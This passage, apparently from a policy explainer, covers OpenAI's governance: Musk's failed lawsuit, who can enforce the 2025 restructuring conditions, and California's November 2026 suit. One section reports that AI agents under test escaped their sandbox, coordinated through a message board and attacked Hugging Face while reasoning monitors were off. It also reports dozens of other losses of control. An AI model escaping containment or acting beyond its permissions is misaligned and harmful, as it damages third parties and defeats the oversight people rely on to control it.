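|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

The last line supports the 2023 press reports of a cap that rose by 20% a year, at least for Microsoft's largest investment.

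Musk called the cap "illusory". He had a point in 2019, when OpenAI was a research laboratory and $250 billion was an enormous sum for it to pay investors. The cap looked less illusory by the trial, when investors valued the company at $852 billion. If the most investors could receive had stayed at $250 billion in total, the nonprofit would have received more under the cap than from 26% of the shares once OpenAI had more than about $340 billion to distribute. The real threshold would have been higher, because later investors had their own caps and Microsoft's was rising.

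Musk also viewed the cap very differently from the campaigners against the recapitalization. Critics such as Not For Private Gain wanted to preserve the nonprofit's right to profits above the cap, while Musk treated the capped-profit company as part of the wrong that OpenAI had done him.

### Musk changes what he is asking for

Until April 2026, Musk wanted money for himself. His expert multiplied the value of OpenAI's business by the nonprofit's share, then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk's gifts, and arrived at more than $100 billion. The expert accepted that some of the nonprofit's economic interests would pass to Musk if he won, so a lawsuit about protecting a charity could have cost it a large part of its wealth.

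Three weeks before the trial he changed course. Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies*, said he would seek nothing for himself and asked for five orders instead:

- a permanent injunction holding OpenAI to its founding commitments;
- the removal of Altman from the nonprofit's board, and of Altman and Brockman as officers of the company;
- the return to the nonprofit of the equity and other benefits the two men had gained;
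- the return to the nonprofit of other improper gains, including Microsoft's;
- the reversal of the for-profit conversion.

These remedies were much closer to what the critics of the restructuring wanted, but they created a legal problem. In May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed the claims that Musk brought on the nonprofit's behalf, ruling that he had no standing to recover money for it. In its reply, OpenAI (2026) said he was now trying to do that. Musk relied on a California statute that lets a plaintiff with standing ask a court to "enjoin, correct" or otherwise remedy a breach of charitable trust. The statute gives him good grounds to seek the injunction, which would have made OpenAI obey the trust, but it is less clear that it lets him recover money for the nonprofit.

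OpenAI also objected that Musk had waited too long to challenge the October 2025 recapitalization. He had not tried to stop the deal before it closed, and his own expert on nonprofits had testified that his "concern is not this [2025] transaction itself" but earlier ones. One of Musk's trial lawyers had told the judge that the attorneys general had "nothing to do with the issues in the case".

### The trial and the verdict

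The trial began in Oakland at the end of April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 30 April Musk testified that he had no contract with OpenAI setting the terms of his donations. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026), he said he had relied on its founding mission and its corporate charter (its certificate of incorporation). "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said. "What more do you need to know?" Not For Private Gain reported that Zico Kolter also told the jury that the Safety and Security Committee had formally delayed two models.

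On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", according to Michigan Public (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that she still had to issue a written ruling.

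California gives a plaintiff three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for the kind of unjust enrichment Musk alleged. Musk sued in August 2024, so those claims had to have arisen no earlier than August 2021 and August 2022, respectively. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives a November 2021 cut-off for a third count, presumably the one against Microsoft, which Musk added to the case in November 2024.

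The dispute was therefore about what Musk knew and when he knew it. He testified before the trial that he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". Altman sent him proposed terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. Musk's only recorded reply asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

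Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he learned the full extent only in 2023. The nonprofit had moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the for-profit arm, and in January the judge saw no evidence that Altman had told him this. A donor can know that a charity has a business partner without knowing that the charity has handed over nearly everything it owns. But after the 2020 post, Musk could not easily claim that he had no reason to look further.

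Anyone trying to enforce a promise that a company abandons gradually would face the same problem. If a donor sues at the first sign of trouble, the company can say it hasn't broken the promise yet, but if she waits until the breach is obvious, it can say she should have noticed years ago.

### Which questions did the court answer?

The rulings settled some questions about who could sue and when. They left the main questions about OpenAI's conduct open.

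| Question | Answer | Type of ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Can a donor sue to enforce a charitable trust? | Yes, in this judge's view of California law | Standing |
| Can Musk recover money on the nonprofit's behalf? | No | Standing |
| Did Musk's gifts create a trust? | Not decided; he could not show it was likely in March 2025 | Proof |
| Did Musk sue in time? | No | Timing, based on what he knew |
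| Did OpenAI break its founding promises? | Not decided | None |
| Did Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI staff count against him? | Not decided | None |
| Was the October 2025 recapitalization lawful? | Not decided | None |

Fortune (2026) and Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026) both noted that the jury never reached Musk's main complaint. The jury's finding that he sued too late also concerned only what Musk himself knew. A suit by an attorney general over something OpenAI did in 2025 or 2026 would concern different events.

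### Did any ruling make the Charter enforceable?

None of these rulings treated the Charter, or a promise triggered by AGI, as legally enforceable. Musk's legal claims were based on older and simpler promises, although OpenAI's vision of AGI was central to the story he told. The Indian Express wrote on the eve of the trial that this vision was at the centre of his allegations.

The dates alone made the Charter weak support for Musk's case. He left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI published the Charter that April. He had already given most of his money by then, so he could hardly have relied on the stop-and-assist clause when he gave it. The return cap and the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's licence came later still, in 2019. Musk might have argued that the just under $10 million he paid for OpenAI's office after leaving the board depended on the Charter, but the conditions he claimed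 were the two from the founding.

Musk's April 2026 notice asked the court to enforce OpenAI's "original charter commitments", which he listed as safety-first development, open research and broad benefit. He described them as the commitments on which the charity was founded, which suggests he meant OpenAI's 2015 aims rather than the Charter. He did not mention the Charter's pledge to stop work to help a rival.

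OpenAI's response to the requested injunction suggests how it would fight an attempt to enforce the Charter. It called the injunction "not remotely administrable" because the court would have to police OpenAI's business decisions indefinitely. A judge asked to enforce the stop-and-assist clause would have even more to supervise, and would first have to decide which rival was close to AGI. A narrower order, such as one forbidding OpenAI to sell a particular asset, would avoid most of this difficulty.

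OpenAI also argued that the injunction would displace the "ongoing supervisory role" of the California and Delaware attorneys general. On the removal of Altman, it pointed out that California law lets only a director, enough of a charity's members or the attorney general ask a court to remove a director. These arguments worked in OpenAI's favour against Musk, but they would make it awkward for the company to dispute Bonta's authority over the nonprofit later.

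Under the January ruling, someone who donated to the nonprofit after April 2018 could also claim that the Charter described the purpose of the gift. The donor would need evidence connecting the gift to the Charter, and OpenAI would invoke the same filing deadlines that defeated Musk's claims.

### Two accounts of the outcome

Musk said the judge and jury had ruled only on a "calendar technicality", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026). He said Altman and Brockman had plainly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" He warned that the result would encourage people to loot charities.

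OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", the Daily Journal reported. Microsoft's spokesperson was more careful, saying the company was pleased that the jury had dismissed the claims as untimely, according to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

Microsoft's version is the most accurate. Musk is right that nobody ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, but that also means he did not prove that it had. The deadline was also more than a technicality, because the jury had to weigh years of emails and testimony before concluding that he had known enough to sue much earlier. Savitt claimed more than the verdict supports, since the jury did not decide why Musk had sued and never reached OpenAI's argument that his own conduct should count against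 him.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge thought he might struggle, because the deadline depended on a question of fact, and appeals courts usually defer to the trial court on those. She said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". In July, International Business Times reported that xAI had appealed to the Ninth Circuit in a separate trade secrets case. It is unclear whether Musk had filed his own appeal by December 2026. If he did and wins, the likely result is further proceedings on whether his gifts created a trust, rather than an immediate ruling that OpenAI broke it.

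## Who can enforce the surviving commitments, and how have they been kept?

California's attorney general can sue the nonprofit over the California memorandum, Delaware's can sue the nonprofit's directors, and the nonprofit can replace the PBC's board. Large shareholders can sue over how the PBC's directors weigh profit against the mission. Ordinary members of the public probably can't do any of this. After almost a year, advocates who monitor the October 2025 conditions could confirm that OpenAI had met only five of the 20. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied on general consumer protection and nuisance law, not the memorandum.

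### California's agreement is with the nonprofit

The California Attorney General's memorandum has two parties, Rob Bonta and OpenAI, Inc., and under paragraph 23 its terms apply only to them. Both have agreed to take disputes to San Francisco Superior Court. Neither can end the agreement alone, but they can end it together without a judge's approval, so a future attorney general friendlier to OpenAI could agree to end it.

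The PBC did not sign the memorandum, although many of the promises in it concern what the PBC will do, such as publishing the Charter and reporting on the mission every year. A company lawyer signed for the nonprofit on 27 October 2025. The PBC could hardly have signed in its present form, because Delaware approved its certificate of incorporation the next morning. If the PBC stopped reporting, California's simplest claim under the memorandum would be against the nonprofit, for failing to make the PBC keep the promise. The memorandum defines "OpenAI" as the nonprofit together with its subsidiaries, but a parent company's signature doesn't normally bind a subsidiary.

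This matters little while the nonprofit can replace the PBC's directors, but if it gave up its Class N stock, it would still owe California the promises without having the means to keep them. Before OpenAI settled the final terms, Dorff and Whitmer (2025) warned in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that the attorneys general might find themselves "commanding a body that lacks the power to execute their judgment". They suggested an independent commission of AI experts as another possible enforcer, but the October agreements did not create one.

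The memorandum sets no fines. A judge could order the nonprofit to do what it promised, which would work well for a simple duty such as publishing a report. Bonta could also argue that his promise not to object no longer holds, since he made it only on condition that OpenAI had left out no important facts. That argument is more useful as a threat, because it is hard to imagine a court undoing the recapitalization after investors had put in another $122 billion.

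Bonta also kept the powers over charities that he had before he signed the memorandum. He can sue the nonprofit's directors for neglecting the mission even if they have fully complied with the memorandum.

### Delaware's attorney general

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings has no contract to enforce, because she issued her statement unilaterally. If OpenAI broke one of her conditions, she could still object to the recapitalization without anyone's consent.

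The Delaware attorney general's main power is over the state's charities. She can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to make the nonprofit's directors follow its mission. State law also lets her ask that court to revoke a corporation's certificate of incorporation if the corporation misuses its powers. She could use this second power against the PBC directly, but no attorney general would lightly try to dissolve a company worth more than $1 trillion.

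### The nonprofit's board

The nonprofit can act faster than either state because it doesn't need a judge. It can dismiss the PBC's directors, refuse consent to major changes, or have the Safety and Security Committee halt a release.

The October terms also called for two contracts between the nonprofit and the PBC. One gives the committee its approval right, and the other promises staff and services to the nonprofit. The nonprofit can sue if the PBC breaks either contract. California receives a copy of the first but is not a party to either, so if the nonprofit chose not to sue, Bonta would have to take action against the nonprofit for that choice.

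Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would be voting to sue, overrule or dismiss themselves.

### Shareholders need 2% of the company

Under Section 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, shareholders can sue over a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit against its mission only if they own at least 2% of its shares, alone or together. At OpenAI's November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, that is $25 billion of stock. The nonprofit and Microsoft easily qualify, and Amazon probably does, but a single employee does not.

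Shareholders who qualify to sue would probably still lose, because under the same statute directors meet the duty if their decision is informed, free of personal interest and not one that every sensible person would reject. Delaware law lets a PBC's board "choose profit over purpose" (Dorff and Whitmer), and most big investors would not object to that choice.

The 2% threshold applies to suits over balancing, and the mission-only rule forbids balancing on safety and security. A shareholder below the threshold could therefore argue that it doesn't apply to a breach of that rule, and bring an ordinary suit on the company's behalf. The argument is reasonable, but no court has considered it for OpenAI.

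### Why the public probably can't sue

Ordinary people can't enforce OpenAI's mission, partly because it is to benefit all of humanity. Courts mostly reserve such lawsuits for attorneys general and people with a special interest. Otherwise, a charity with billions of beneficiaries could face billions of plaintiffs. The judge in Musk's case would let a donor sue over a gift made for a specific purpose, but that doesn't help people who fear unsafe AGI and never donated.

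The memorandum and Delaware's statute offer no better route to enforcement. The memorandum applies only to its parties, although Bonta signed it on behalf of the people of California. Under Delaware's statute, a PBC's directors owe no duty to someone merely because of that person's interest in the company's public benefit.

California's Unfair Competition Law partly gets around this by letting private plaintiffs sue a business over unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices that cost them money or property. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses it against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Public Citizen is another plaintiff, and Whitmer is one of the lawyers.

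The plaintiffs will have to show that they lost something. California's supreme court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can do this by showing it diverted staff to fight the practice, so they have a chance. But they begin with AI agents that escaped from testing and the danger of losing control of AI, not with what OpenAI promised the attorneys general. A victory might therefore make OpenAI safer without establishing that the public can enforce those promises.

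### The advocates' assessment of the first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on each of the 20 conditions.

| Rating | Number | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | California headquarters; nonprofit's Class N powers; shared mission; publication of the Charter; committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Nonprofit directors' duties; charitable assets in California; nonprofit's approval of major changes; committee's approval right; its chair's access to PBC meetings; meetings with the attorneys general; notice of major changes; training for shared directors |
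| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teens and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only rule on safety; staff and resources for the nonprofit; majority of independent directors |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | Second nonprofit-only director; annual mission report |

"Presumed compliant" means only that Not For Private Gain saw no public sign of a breach. The contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right has this rating, though OpenAI has said nothing about it publicly. The group opposed the restructuring, so its favourable ratings are more persuasive than its unfavourable ones.

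The best evidence that a condition has changed OpenAI's behaviour comes from Zico Kolter, the committee's chair. He testified in the Musk trial to "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more information had held up a release on other occasions, and he reported no pushback from the company. That could mean the PBC respects the committee or that the committee has asked for little. It is hard to tell without knowing which models it delayed, for how long and why.

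### The attack on Hugging Face

The committee faced its hardest test in July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI didn't realise for a week that its models were responsible.

There had been warnings. Not For Private Gain assembled the sequence from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

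- 12 May: The agents begin to communicate through an improvised message board.
- 27 June: OpenAI's responders link suspicious activity to the tests but advise that stopping them "was not required".
- 4 July: The agents crash an internal server.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests after a repair.

OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests.

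The nonprofit's committee is supposed to oversee safety in the development of models as well as their release, so its job included overseeing these tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

Not For Private Gain cites the attack as a reason to think OpenAI may have broken the mission-only rule. This would be hard to prove, because the rule restricts what the PBC's directors may consider, and engineers, not directors, may well have decided to resume the tests. An attorney general would need evidence that the directors knew of the danger and let money influence their response. If they didn't know, the failure looks more like poor oversight.

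### An understaffed overseer

Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit had hired people to make grants but had not appointed a chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to deny the nonprofit's oversight role. His description was still odd, because the nonprofit has a committee that can overrule the PBC on safety.

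The PBC has to supply the staff the nonprofit reasonably needs, so a shortage means either the PBC has refused a request or the nonprofit hasn't made one. Only a refusal would clearly break the condition, but a failure to ask might be worse, because it would mean the nonprofit wasn't trying to do its job.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second safety policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and with European rules. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking this policy. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, with no commitment to stop development when a model reaches the critical level of danger. The group also reads it as applying mostly to models that OpenAI has released, while the July attack came from models under test. OpenAI's stricter promises are therefore in the Preparedness Framework,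 which the state has less power to enforce.

### Two directors out of eleven

In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Both run companies that are OpenAI customers. Because they serve on both boards, neither counts toward the nonprofit's late October deadline for a second director who serves only on its own board.

It met the deadline on 9 September by appointing Paul Christiano, the AI safety specialist. The advocacy page *OpenAI Report Card* concedes that this satisfied the condition but calls it the bare minimum and says it may have been a public relations move. The timing supports some suspicion, since OpenAI was under attack over its safety record. But Christiano was a serious choice if the nonprofit wanted a director who would ask hard questions about safety.

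The memorandum also contains a small ambiguity that the advocates don't raise. Paragraph 14 requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" refers to October 2025, one of the directors at that time should have left the PBC's board, and adding a new director doesn't meet the requirement. "Current" more naturally means serving when the deadline arrives, and California has not publicly objected.

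Christiano and Kolter can't outvote the nine shared directors, but they can put awkward questions on the record and tell Bonta's office what they have seen.

Some of the shared directors also have outside interests that make independence harder. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that about two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo owned stakes. It also reports that Altman has more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. These interests don't prove that a director put personal gain first, but the PBC's own board decides which of its members count as independent.

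*OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission during the restructuring, but Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI compliant with its promise to preserve the mission. The memorandum protects the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate, whereas the word "safely" came from a description in the nonprofit's tax returns. Dropping the word was a poor signal but probably not a breach.

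### The annual report

The PBC must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress towards the mission. If the year runs from the recapitalization, the first was due by 28 October 2026. OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain made its assessment in September. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since, or used it to comment on the stop-and-assist clause.

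Even if the report is published on time, it might reveal little, because the attorneys general did not specify what it must contain or require anyone to check it, and a company can describe almost any new product as progress towards benefiting humanity. Not For Private Gain proposed eight topics for the report, including how OpenAI defines "safety and security", when the committee has used its powers and what it knew before the Hugging Face attack. A report that covered them would tell the public more about compliance than anything OpenAI has published so far.

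### California sues OpenAI

Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the nonprofit and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state says OpenAI assured customers and the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, while removing the models' safeguards and missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. It adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's office has called these "cyber incidents",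 according to The Vanguard USA, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that they are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing and letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. It argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe tests.

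The suit does not ask the court to enforce any of the October 2025 conditions, because neither claim is for breach of the memorandum or of a charitable trust. The state also doesn't mention the memorandum in the complaint's opening paragraphs.

That choice makes sense because general state law applies to the PBC directly, and the state doesn't have to prove what any director was thinking. The state can also seek profits that OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant could owe up to $200,000. If it counted a million customers who had each received a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. Any penalty the nonprofit paid would come out of charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to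 protect.

The lawsuit could still help Bonta enforce the memorandum later. California blames the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If internal documents showed that the PBC's directors shared those priorities when they made safety decisions, he would have much of the evidence he needed for a case under the mission-only rule. Paragraph 23 reserves his right to bring other lawsuits, so he didn't give up either option by signing.

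The complaint also casts doubt on how much the memorandum has helped California supervise OpenAI. In paragraph 18, OpenAI promised the attorney general's office regular meetings and "timely information" about its operations. Yet the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Paragraph 18 concerns information for scheduled meetings, so a poor response to a subpoena doesn't necessarily breach it. But if OpenAI had been giving candid answers every quarter, the office should have had less need to sue for information.

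### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading AI companies had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company took the problem seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office. He also pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to its technical and independent reports on the attack, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

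Pusateri has a point about other companies, since Anthropic's and Meta's models have also entered outside systems without permission. That may help OpenAI against the nuisance claim if it can show it took as much care as its competitors. But it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself had described the attack as a "warning shot". No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

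### What a stock market listing could change

Not For Private Gain cites press reports that OpenAI might list its shares in 2027 or sooner. After a listing, the memorandum would remain in force, but more people could go to court.

Shareholders of a listed Delaware public benefit corporation can sue over the balance between profit and the mission if together they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. If OpenAI listed at its current valuation, they would need about 1/12,500 as much stock as they do now. A few former employees could probably qualify together, but they would face the same lenient test of the directors' decisions, and shareholders who wanted higher profits could sue just as easily.

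A listing would also require OpenAI to disclose more. A prospectus normally describes special classes of shares, important contracts and directors' conflicts of interest, so it might finally reveal the terms of the committee's approval right and the nonprofit's warrant. If it misled investors about those arrangements, they could sue for their own losses, and that risk would give OpenAI a reason to describe the nonprofit's powers accurately. *OpenAI Report Card* says ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings before a listing.

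Selling new shares could weaken the nonprofit's control by diluting its stake further, which would make it easier for the other shareholders to reach the two-thirds majority that can remove a PBC director. If all ordinary shares vote, removing a director would take about 85% of the other shareholders' votes when the nonprofit holds about 22%, and about 78% if it held 15%. The yearly limit on removals would still apply, and the nonprofit would still choose the replacements.

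Stock exchange rules on independent directors may not help much. The main US exchanges normally require a majority of independent directors, but they exempt a company if one shareholder holds more than half the votes for its board. OpenAI might qualify because the nonprofit elects the whole PBC board through its Class N stock. The PBC's board could then continue to judge for itself which of its members were independent.

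Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights will survive a listing. OpenAI can't lawfully remove the Class N powers without the nonprofit's approval and 21 days' notice to California. But investors could make their money conditional on weaker nonprofit control, as earlier investors made theirs conditional on removing the return cap. Nine of the 11 people voting on whether the nonprofit should agree would also be directors of the company seeking the money.
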